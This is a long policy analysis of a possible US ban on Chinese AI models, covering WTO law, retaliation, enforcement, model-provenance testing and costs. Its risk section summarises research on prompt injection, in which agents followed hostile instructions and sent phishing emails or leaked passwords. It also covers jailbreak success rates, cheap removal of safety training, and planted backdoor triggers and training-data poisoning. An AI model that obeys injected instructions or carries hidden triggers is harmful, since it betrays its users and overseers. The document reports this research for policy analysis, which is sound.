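Suppose Congress banned Chinese models, both hosted and downloaded, but left equally capable American open models alone. For hosted models, the ban would violate the market-access promise. It would also violate most-favoured-nation treatment, because a French company like Mistral could still sell access to its own models. The United States could reply that Chinese and French models aren't similar services. *Digital Trade in Analogue Regime* (Kwak, 2015) notes that WTO judges avoided questions of similarity in both internet cases. But in a 2016 dispute over Argentine financial rules, the Appellate Body said that panels may presume services are similar if a measure distinguishes them only by origin.

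The United States would then need an exception. The general exceptions allow measures to protect public order, but only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. They also allow measures needed to enforce privacy laws. A panel would ask why American models with the same abilities were still on sale, and the answer would depend on the reason for the ban.

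| Reason for the ban | Why exempt American models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data goes to China | American companies aren't subject to Chinese law | It doesn't apply to weights on American servers |
| Hidden flaws in the weights | A Chinese developer may be under pressure from Beijing | Officials would need evidence, and could test models from every country |
| Skill at cyberattacks | No good reason, since an attacker can use either model | It repeats the mistake over horse racing |
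| Protecting American developers | This is the aim of the ban | No general exception covers it |

The data argument is the strongest, but China would point to milder measures, such as requiring Moonshot to keep American users' data on servers in the United States.

The United States would find the security exception hard to use because it is cooperating with China on AI. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The panel on Hong Kong labels treated continued cooperation as evidence against an emergency. Washington could point to Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and to tension over Taiwan, which are stronger grounds for a security claim than an oversupply of steel. But a panel would still ask why those tensions justified banning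 a model used for ordinary tasks such as sorting invoices.

A ban limited to weapons and military suppliers would be much safer, because it could rely on the separate clause on supplying the military.

### Why a ruling might change little

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had gone beyond their powers, and the body fell below three in December 2019. Its last member left in 2020. A losing country can still appeal, and the WTO can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Until the report is adopted, the winner can't get permission to retaliate.

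The United States appealed the steel and labelling rulings in January 2023, and nobody has heard the appeals. China used the same tactic in 2023 when it appealed a panel ruling against the tariffs it had imposed on American goods in response to the steel tariffs.

American courts wouldn't enforce a ruling either. The law Congress passed to join the WTO gives American statutes priority over WTO agreements and bars private parties from challenging federal measures as violations of them. Moonshot's American customers therefore couldn't use the GATS in court.

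A European ban on Chinese models would be riskier because the EU couldn't escape a ruling by appealing. The EU and China are among the WTO members that have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators while the Appellate Body is not working. In July 2025 the arbitrators decided an EU complaint about Chinese court orders in patent cases.

### Chinese retaliation

China doesn't need the WTO's permission to retaliate against a ban. In September, it threatened to respond if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson also noted that American companies can use China's open models, and that some have disclosed distilling large numbers of them.

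On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products or services built on them, and ordered agencies to remove any they already had. The next day the ministry called the order "discriminatory" and also condemned recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets (Xinhua's report, *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

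The order discriminates, but it is probably legal under WTO rules. The main GATS obligations don't cover services that governments buy for their own use, and China hasn't joined the separate WTO agreement on government procurement. The ministry's threat was also milder than it sounds. According to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), it promised "all necessary measures" in response to actions that "substantively" harm China's interests, without naming any measure.

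In November the ministry again threatened countermeasures, this time over Commerce's rule on remote access to AI chips. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the warning came days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

China can carry out these threats in several ways. Its unreliable entity list, the counterpart of the American Entity List, can bar a foreign company from trading or investing in China. A 2021 law lets officials freeze the assets of people and organisations that help impose foreign sanctions on China. Regulators can also open antitrust cases against American companies, as they did against Nvidia in 2024. In 2023, after a security review, they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. A ban on K3 in American power grids would be similar.

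China's most powerful tool for retaliation is its control over materials. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, robots and weapons. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing in China, so retaliation for a model ban would probably hurt other American industries. Those industries have little to gain from the ban and would lobby against it.

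### China's own rules for models

American officials can reasonably reply that China already keeps out most American models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. Regulators can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. No leading American chatbot is known to have completed this process, and Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones in China.

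These rules may violate China's own GATS commitments, since China also listed data processing without limits on cross-border supply. China would reply that Chinese companies face the same assessment. American companies have also partly shut themselves out of the Chinese market. OpenAI cut off API users in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in 2025.

But China's rules are narrower than an American ban on weights would be. They exempt research and internal use that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese company can run Meta's Llama for its own staff.

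On 16 October 2026, Beijing also proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its own list of export bans and restrictions. The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a threshold that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

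The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not cover K3's weights, but it might cover those of K3's successor. The ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a lab may need approval before it first publishes the weights of a very large model. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

The draft doesn't cover access through APIs, websites and apps. If Beijing adopts it and grants few licences, Chinese labs would have a reason to keep their best models on their own servers, where an American ban would be much easier to enforce.

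## Can a ban be enforced once the weights are public?

The United States could enforce a ban only in part. It could stop American companies from selling access to Kimi K3, which would put the model out of reach for most people because few have the hardware to run it. But it couldn't recall the copies that people already have, and it has no practical way to stop someone from running a small Chinese model on a laptop.

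Officials would also have to recognise a banned model after someone has retrained and renamed it. Tests for this have made few errors in trials, but they are much less reliable at detecting new models trained on a banned model's answers.

### The developer, the hub and the mirrors

Moonshot could shut down its own API as quickly as Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June, but it could not control a copy of K3 on someone else's server in Ohio.

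American officials have little direct power over a Beijing company, so they would have to give orders to the American companies between Moonshot and its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an individual or small company could get around a block on DeepSeek's website with a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from another country. Removing the app from stores and blocking payments would still deter many people.

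The official copies of K3 are on Hugging Face, which would have to obey an American order to delete them. Finding the modified copies is harder. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and cites earlier research showing that more than 60% of its models list no parent, the model they were made from. Uploaders can leave the parent field blank, and Hugging Face doesn't verify what they enter.

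American law doesn't clearly make a website responsible for the AI models it distributes. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, has called for Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, but acknowledges that it is unclear how much checking a site like Hugging Face should have to do. Under copyright law, a website is generally not liable for its users' uploads if it removes infringing files when the owner complains. A model ban could work the same way, but the government would have to find each copy before it could request its removal.

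Anyone who has the weights can publish them again. Tom's Hardware notes that copies of open models are on other public repositories and on torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from each other without a central server. Alibaba runs a model hub in China, ModelScope, which an American order wouldn't bind. American internet providers also have no general system for blocking foreign websites. Congress considered a bill to create one but dropped it in 2012 after a public outcry.

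K3's weights have been public since 27 July, and an attempt to withdraw a model can fail even a day after its release. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had downloaded the model put copies back on Hugging Face, and hosting companies sold access to it.

### How many people can run K3?

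A model's size is its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each, which makes the answers slightly worse. At 4 bits, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes. Real files are a little larger because the usual formats keep some weights at higher precision. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir tested a 4.4-gigabyte, 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model.

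| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Download at 100 megabits per second | What can run it at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 minutes | A laptop |
| The largest Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | About 200 GB | 4 hours | An expensive desktop computer |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 520 GB | 12 hours | A server with eight data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | Two such servers |

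Downloading K3 is therefore easy, if slow, but running it is expensive. A computer running K3 has to hold the weights in memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $300,000.

A user willing to accept slow answers could spend much less by keeping most of the weights in cheaper ordinary memory. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active at a time, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This setup might satisfy a researcher, but it would be too slow for a company with thousands of customers.

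A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce for the largest models, because most of their users have to rent computing power from a company that officials can find, and hardest for small models, which account for most downloads from Hugging Face.

This advantage shrinks over time for any given level of ability. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). It fell partly because smaller models caught up. Work that takes K3 and two servers today may run on a desktop in a few years.

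### Cloud hosts

American companies that sell access to Chinese models are the best target for a ban. They advertise which models they offer, charge for them and own or rent data centres in the United States. The Commerce Department could prohibit the sales, as it prohibited Americans from reselling Kaspersky's software. Officials could check compliance by reading a company's price list or buying access themselves.

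A ban on sales would miss customers who rent computers and install the model themselves. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what a customer runs, and from the outside K3 would look much like any other large model. The government could require cloud companies to ask, but it would be relying on the customers' answers.

Americans could also get around a ban by using foreign hosts. The Indian AI company Sarvam has started selling Chinese models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. An American developer could send requests to a company like Sarvam as easily as to one in Texas. Commerce could forbid Americans to buy the service and ask payment companies to help enforce this, which would probably stop large customers. Tom's Hardware adds that a company could also run a banned model through a foreign subsidiary, though cloud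 companies' identity checks and American export law, which applies abroad, might prevent this.

### Companies and individuals

When a company runs a model on its own machines, outsiders can see little evidence of it. Airbnb, for example, pays Alibaba nothing for the version of Qwen that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. A company could even run a model in a data centre with no internet connection.

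But companies have records and employees that can reveal which models they use. The House committees learned about Airbnb's and DoorDash's models by requesting documents and briefings, without any technical monitoring. Lying to federal investigators is a crime. Under a 2022 law, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of large penalties for violations of IEEPA, the law behind the ICTS rules, if the Treasury or the Justice Department brings the case. A company that secretly kept using K3 could be reported by any engineer who knew.

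Managers may not know what their staff are running. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure includes organisations that only suspected this, and it covers chatbots more than downloaded models, so it is weak evidence of how many people would break a federal ban. An employee with a 4-gigabyte model on a laptop would be harder to notice than one who visits a chatbot's website.

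A ban is almost impossible to enforce against individuals who run models at home. Gomes argues that restrictions without a good alternative push people from services that can be audited to unmonitored use. This is a reasonable worry about cloud services, because a host can log requests and cut off a customer who is planning an attack. It is weaker for people who already run models at home, because their use was not monitored before the restrictions.

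A ban on downloads would also be unlikely to deter the people officials fear most, such as criminals who already break into banks. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cited reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks this autumn used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

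### Recognising a model after someone changes it

Websites often identify a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, so Hugging Face could quickly find every exact copy of K3. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights produces a different hash. Compressing K3 to 4 bits, for example, would change its hash. A ban that listed files by hash would miss almost every version that people use, so a workable rule has to cover derivatives, as the Senate's proposed defence bill would for the Pentagon.

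Security is another reason to trace a model's ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that derivatives inherit their parents' weaknesses. Hostile prompts tuned against an original model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts tuned against unrelated models did.

The most accurate tests compare weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they still closely match the parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the same positions in each model and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. In tests on public models whose makers had documented their origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 models scored and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

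Zero errors in 107 attempts is consistent with a true error rate of almost 3%. If officials scanned all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face with an error rate of 1%, they would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. Bin Adil and Aamir designed the tool to withhold judgement when the evidence is mixed, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

Merged models are harder to trace. The tool estimated the shares of three models in a published merge to within about one percentage point, but it still labelled the result ambiguous. It also needs the user to supply a list of possible parents. It missed a model made by extending an existing one from 32 layers to 48, because it can't compare models with different numbers of layers.

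Thakur and Khoury designed their method to resist disguise. It still works if a developer rearranges a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats simpler comparisons. The method perfectly separated 21 related pairs of models from 24 unrelated pairs, but those models had about 30 million parameters each, and K3 is more than 90,000 times larger. The method also can't show which of two related models came first, though release dates would often show that.

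A company can dispute even a correct match between its model and another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that the weights of one of Huawei's Pangu models were suspiciously similar to Qwen's. Huawei denied copying, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A government that fined companies based on such tests would need an examiner whom both sides trusted.

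Tracing a model's ancestry doesn't settle its nationality either. In 2024, Llama3-V, a model by students at Stanford, turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a Chinese lab had built on Meta's Llama 3. Even a perfect ancestry test would find both American and Chinese ancestors in Llama3-V.

### Testing a model by its answers

Officials often can't get a product's weights. Cursor's customers, for example, see only its models' output. But a model derived from another tends to give similar answers, and researchers can test for that without the weights.

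Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another by sending random prompts to both and checking whether they chose the same next token more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the real derivatives. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and they warn that heavy retraining can hide the link.

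*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether two models are related. For each original model, the researchers picked 40 questions that it consistently got wrong in an unusual way, since a model that makes the same odd mistakes is probably a relative. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the test caught 87.8% of related pairs. Four older tests caught between 7% and 19%, partly because the researchers had prompted some models in a different format from others. When every model received the same format, the best older test caught about 82%.

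Even with a 1% false positive rate, a large share of accusations can be false if few products contain a banned model. Suppose officials tested 10,000 AI products and 500 of them used one. They would catch about 439 of those but also flag 95 that didn't, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use the test alone for enforcement. They also assumed that developers weren't trying to evade the test, which would no longer be a safe assumption under a ban.

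### Tracing distillation

Comparing weights cannot show that one model was distilled from another, because the distilled model has its own weights. The Senate's definition of a derivative includes distilled models, so officials would need some other proof of distillation.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can often identify the teacher, the model whose answers were used to train a student model, if an earlier version of the student is available. The method checks which candidate teacher's answers became much more predictable to the student between the two versions. In 19 controlled cases with four candidates each, it identified the teacher almost every time. Without the earlier version, a simple measure of how predictable the answers were never picked the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen or OpenAI's open model,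 although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

Those were simple cases, in which the student learned from one teacher at the end of its training. A commercial developer might mix answers from several models with its own data, a case Rawat and colleagues leave for later research. Their method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

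Watermarks could give stronger evidence. If a developer subtly biases its model's choice of words, a model trained on the output picks up the same bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96% to 100% of models distilled from watermarked ones, with a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. But the original model's developer has to add the watermark in advance. Anthropic could use one to show that Moonshot had trained on Claude. To enforce a ban on models distilled from K3 this way, the United States would need Moonshot to watermark K3's answers, which Moonshot has no reason to do.

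### How Cursor's base model came to light

The best-known case of a hidden Chinese model was discovered without any of these tests. Anysphere launched Composer 2, its flagship coding model for Cursor, in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had set up a program to read the requests Cursor was sending, according to VentureBeat. One contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5".

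Anysphere quickly closed the leak, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have named the base model from the start. Anysphere had done nothing illegal, since it used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership. But Cursor's customers learned about the base model only because Anysphere had forgotten to hide a label. Anysphere had blocked this kind of inspection in its previous model, Composer 1.5.

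The case also shows how hard it is to say when a derivative stops being Chinese. An Anysphere executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3 on Anysphere's own coding benchmark, compared with 36.0 for K2.5. By computing and performance, Composer 2 is largely an American product, but it was built on a Chinese model, and any hidden flaw in K2.5 might have survived the retraining.

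A model's undisclosed origin matters more when the customer works for the government. In his July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2026) wrote that major defence contractors use Cursor to build software for the Pentagon.

### What happened to earlier bans on files

Governments and industries have tried to suppress files before. They mostly failed to remove them, but they often kept them out of commercial products.

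In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption much as it did weapons, but copies of PGP soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

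The same rules worked on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, gave foreign users a version with deliberately weak encryption, although anyone could get PGP for free. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that about a quarter of the web servers offering secure connections still accepted the weak encryption.

The film industry had a similar experience with DeCSS, the DVD program in the *Corley* case. When the studios won their order against the hacker magazine in 2000, hundreds of sites already offered copies, and protesters were printing the code on T-shirts. But the studios did stop companies from selling similar products. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after losing in court, and RealNetworks withdrew its DVD copier and paid the studios $4.5 million in 2010.

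The best measurements of how well blocking works come from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. Economists led by Brett Danaher found that blocking one leading site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012 didn't increase the use of legal services. People moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. In 2014 the courts blocked 53 sites at once. Visits to those sites fell by about 90%, total piracy among the people affected fell by 22%, and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%.

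An order against Hugging Face alone would probably have much the same result as the 2012 block, since developers would turn to another hub. A wider block would do more, but less than it did for films, because a company needs to download K3 only once, while people who pirate films keep returning for new ones. On the other hand, developers can switch to a free American model, which makes it easier to give up a Chinese one.

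Threatening individuals has had short-lived effects. In 2003 the American record industry began suing people who shared music online, and it eventually sued about 35,000. The share of American internet users who told the Pew Research Center that they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% that year, though some may have stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share had risen again to about 22%.

### Would deterring large companies be enough?

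Supporters of restrictions can reply that they don't need to stop everyone if cautious large companies drop Chinese models on their own.

Some early evidence supports this. Anysphere told the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, even though no ban was in force, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. But this is only a plan to explore, and Anysphere isn't a typical company. SpaceX, a major government contractor, bought Cursor in August and has its own family of models, Grok, that could replace Kimi.

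Other companies would lose more by obeying a ban. Tom's Hardware compares DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which costs $0.87 per million output tokens, with Claude Fable 5 at $50. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase uses Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and its chief executive says they helped cut its AI spending nearly in half. A large listed company would probably still obey a clear ban, but a ten-person startup with the same savings might risk ignoring it.

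Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the ban. If officials want to keep Chinese models out of banks and power companies, deterrence could achieve most of that goal, and it could also help American developers win business customers. It would do very little to stop criminals from using open models for cyberattacks, because they are the least likely to be deterred.

Officials could also focus on future versions instead of trying to recall old ones. A ban on all of Moonshot's models would cover K4 before any company had built a product on it. The models are also growing, from 1.04 trillion parameters in K2.5 to 2.8 trillion in K3. If that continues, even fewer customers will be able to run the newest one without a host.

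Smaller versions of a model would weaken this strategy. DeepSeek released its small distilled models on the same day as R1, and the smallest could run on a laptop. If Moonshot did the same with K4, an American ban would keep the full model off commercial servers while people downloaded the small versions from mirror sites.

China might do more than the United States to cut off new weights. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. An American ban can only make a published model harder to use, whereas the export restrictions China proposed in October might stop a lab from publishing a model at all.

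## What would a broad ban prevent and cost, compared with narrower measures?

A broad ban would be least effective against the dangers that officials have documented most thoroughly. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whether American or Chinese, and criminals would ignore a ban. Chinese models do pose some additional risks. A hosted model may send users' data to China, censorship shapes some answers, and Beijing could press a developer to plant a flaw. Governments can reduce these risks at lower cost than a ban by restricting hosted services and keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems.

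The costs of a ban would fall mainly on startups, researchers and security teams. A company as large as Airbnb could afford to switch.

### What American testers found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so the results concern the models and not the app. The most worrying result came from tests of agents, programs that let a model act by itself, for example by reading and sending email. When given material containing hostile instructions, agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents running American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords, all inside a simulation.

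R1-0528's safeguards were also easy to get around. When testers used a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results are strong evidence about DeepSeek's 2025 models and weaker evidence about Chinese models in general. Only one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had public weights, so the gap may reflect how much safety training each lab did more than where it is based. An American host can also add its own filters to a model, which tests of the weights alone don't capture. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) repeated the 12-fold figure in a June assessment of seven Chinese developers, but R1-0528 was a year old by then.

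CAISI found a risk that does come from China when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025. The model censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English. In the earlier DeepSeek tests, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. This risk matters a great deal for summarising the news but little for sorting support tickets.

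### Insecure code and hidden triggers

Chinese models may also write worse code when prompts mention sensitive subjects. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, adding politically sensitive details to some of the prompts. R1 wrote code with a severe flaw 19% of the time without these details, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had done this on purpose and suggested it was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules.

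China's rules plausibly explain the extra eight points, but they don't explain the other 19. All language models sometimes write insecure code, so a careful company checks the code whichever model wrote it.

In his July letter, Senator Cotton claimed more broadly that Chinese models produce lower-quality, more vulnerable code "when the user is American", citing the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells security services to the government. Far more prompts come from Americans than mention Tibet, so this finding would matter much more than CrowdStrike's if other researchers confirmed it.

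The worst case is a hidden trigger that a developer plants deliberately. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers showed this is possible by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better. Cotton warned that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese weights and that audits give only limited assurance, but his letter gives no example of a backdoor.

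A ban on Chinese models would remove only some of this risk. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a trigger in models of several sizes by adding just 250 documents to the training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but the experiment suggests that an outsider could tamper with an American model by publishing text on the web.

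Chinese models differ in motive, since Beijing can put pressure on a Chinese lab. But published weights are a poor place to hide a flaw, because researchers everywhere can examine them for years. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that looks for triggers in a model's files, though it misses some kinds. A saboteur would do better with a hosted model, because the developer can change the answers for a single customer and leave nothing to inspect. That is a reason to treat Moonshot's API more strictly than K3's weights.

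Of the risks a ban might address, misuse depends least on whether a model is Chinese. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees' joint report describes an attempt to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model. The attempt cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. But in 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from an American model, Meta's Llama 2, for less than $200. The risk that attackers will use free models to write cyberattack tools therefore applies to every strong open model.

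### The dependence argument

The two House committee chairmen base much of their case on dependence on Chinese models. Their November report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, makes five findings: companies use Chinese models widely and in ways that are hard to track; low cost and near-frontier quality drive that use; the models rely partly on abilities extracted from American ones; Beijing uses open weights to build dependence; and the risks are growing. On the third finding, the chairmen also blame American companies, citing a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs.

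The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" as evidence of a strategy. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents show that Beijing welcomes dependence, but not that companies like Airbnb have become dependent.

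The evidence from companies is thin. DoorDash's 25 model families, at its threshold of $5,000 each, could together represent as little as $125,000. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* quotes Airbnb as saying that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". The best evidence that switching models is difficult is DoorDash's estimate that replacing an embedded one could take up to six months, which is far less than the years carriers have spent removing Huawei radios.

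Downloaded weights also protect a company from a sudden cut-off like the one Anthropic's customers suffered in June. A company that has K3's weights could lose access to future versions but not to K3.

The chairmen's stronger argument is that dependence could grow unnoticed, as it did among Cursor's customers. If many products came to rely on new Chinese models and Beijing then stopped their release, the products' makers would all need replacements at the same time.

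### What a ban would cost

A broad ban would cost companies that use foreign models for routine work little. Airbnb's customised Qwen summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If each took 3,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million tokens a day. An American model that cost $1 more per million tokens would add about $270,000 a year, and one that cost $10 more would add $2.7 million, compared with Airbnb's annual revenue of more than $10 billion.

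The cost would be much higher for companies that sell AI products, since models are one of their main expenses. If the ban covered models derived from foreign ones, these companies would also lose money they had already spent. Anysphere did most of the training behind Composer 2 itself, and that work would be worthless if it had to withdraw the model because it was built on a Moonshot model. Anysphere has SpaceX behind it, but a startup in the same position might close.

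A broad ban would also burden companies that have never used a Chinese model. American labs have been cutting prices under Chinese competition, and a ban would ease that pressure. Companies would have to check whether their software contains Chinese models. The Section 889 declarations on Huawei equipment take each respondent a little under two hours a year. The United States has more than six million businesses with employees, so a similar declaration from all of them would take nearly 12 million hours a year.

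The chairmen seem to accept that companies lack a good alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigation asked whether American policy spares companies from choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A ban imposed before a good alternative exists would leave companies with only the expensive or proprietary American models.

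### Would a ban hurt defenders more than attackers?

Security teams use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it turned to Zhipu's GLM 5.2 after its break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to think about this trade-off by modeling a developer that withholds a powerful AI system, which leaves both attackers and defenders looking for a substitute.

Each group finds one at a random time. If it does so at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

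1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline sets λ, the yearly rate of finding a substitute, at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or distil a hosted model, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Attackers then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the system delays the defenders more.

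An American ban on Chinese model weights would put American defenders at a disadvantage to foreign attackers. Moonshot would still publish its models, so attackers abroad could download them on the day of release, while defenders who obeyed the law would have to wait for another model.

The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that different values can make any of his four release policies the best one. Amateur attackers can also reverse the result, because they have few substitutes and gain the most from a free download. American defenders might not wait long if American labs gave them a strong model that didn't refuse legitimate security work. But a ban would need an exemption for such work. The TikTok law, which allows security research, offers a precedent.

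### What the two sides want

Few prominent figures in this debate want a general ban. Cotton asked Commerce to extend the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He argued this would send an "unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He also expects customers to choose an American open model if a good one exists.

The 179 companies that wrote to the administration in July opposed any restrictions on Chinese open weights. Even Anthropic, which didn't sign their letter, is against a blanket ban.

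These positions don't fit David Sacks's accusation that the closed labs want to eliminate their free competitors, though the labs would certainly gain from a ban. A better version of his worry is that narrow rules could have the same effect as a ban if they scared companies away from all open models.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. His point is strongest for utilities, because much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. In August, Adam Thierer complained in the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" and a dysfunctional Congress.

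### The order against DeepSeek

The clearest restriction now in force is a procurement exclusion. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the department didn't publish it until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it covers both DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

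The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provides the legal basis for excluding a supplier from federal procurement. A council of officials from several agencies reviews the supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The act covers software and cloud services by name, so an exclusion doesn't depend on whether a file counts as an import. An excluded company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

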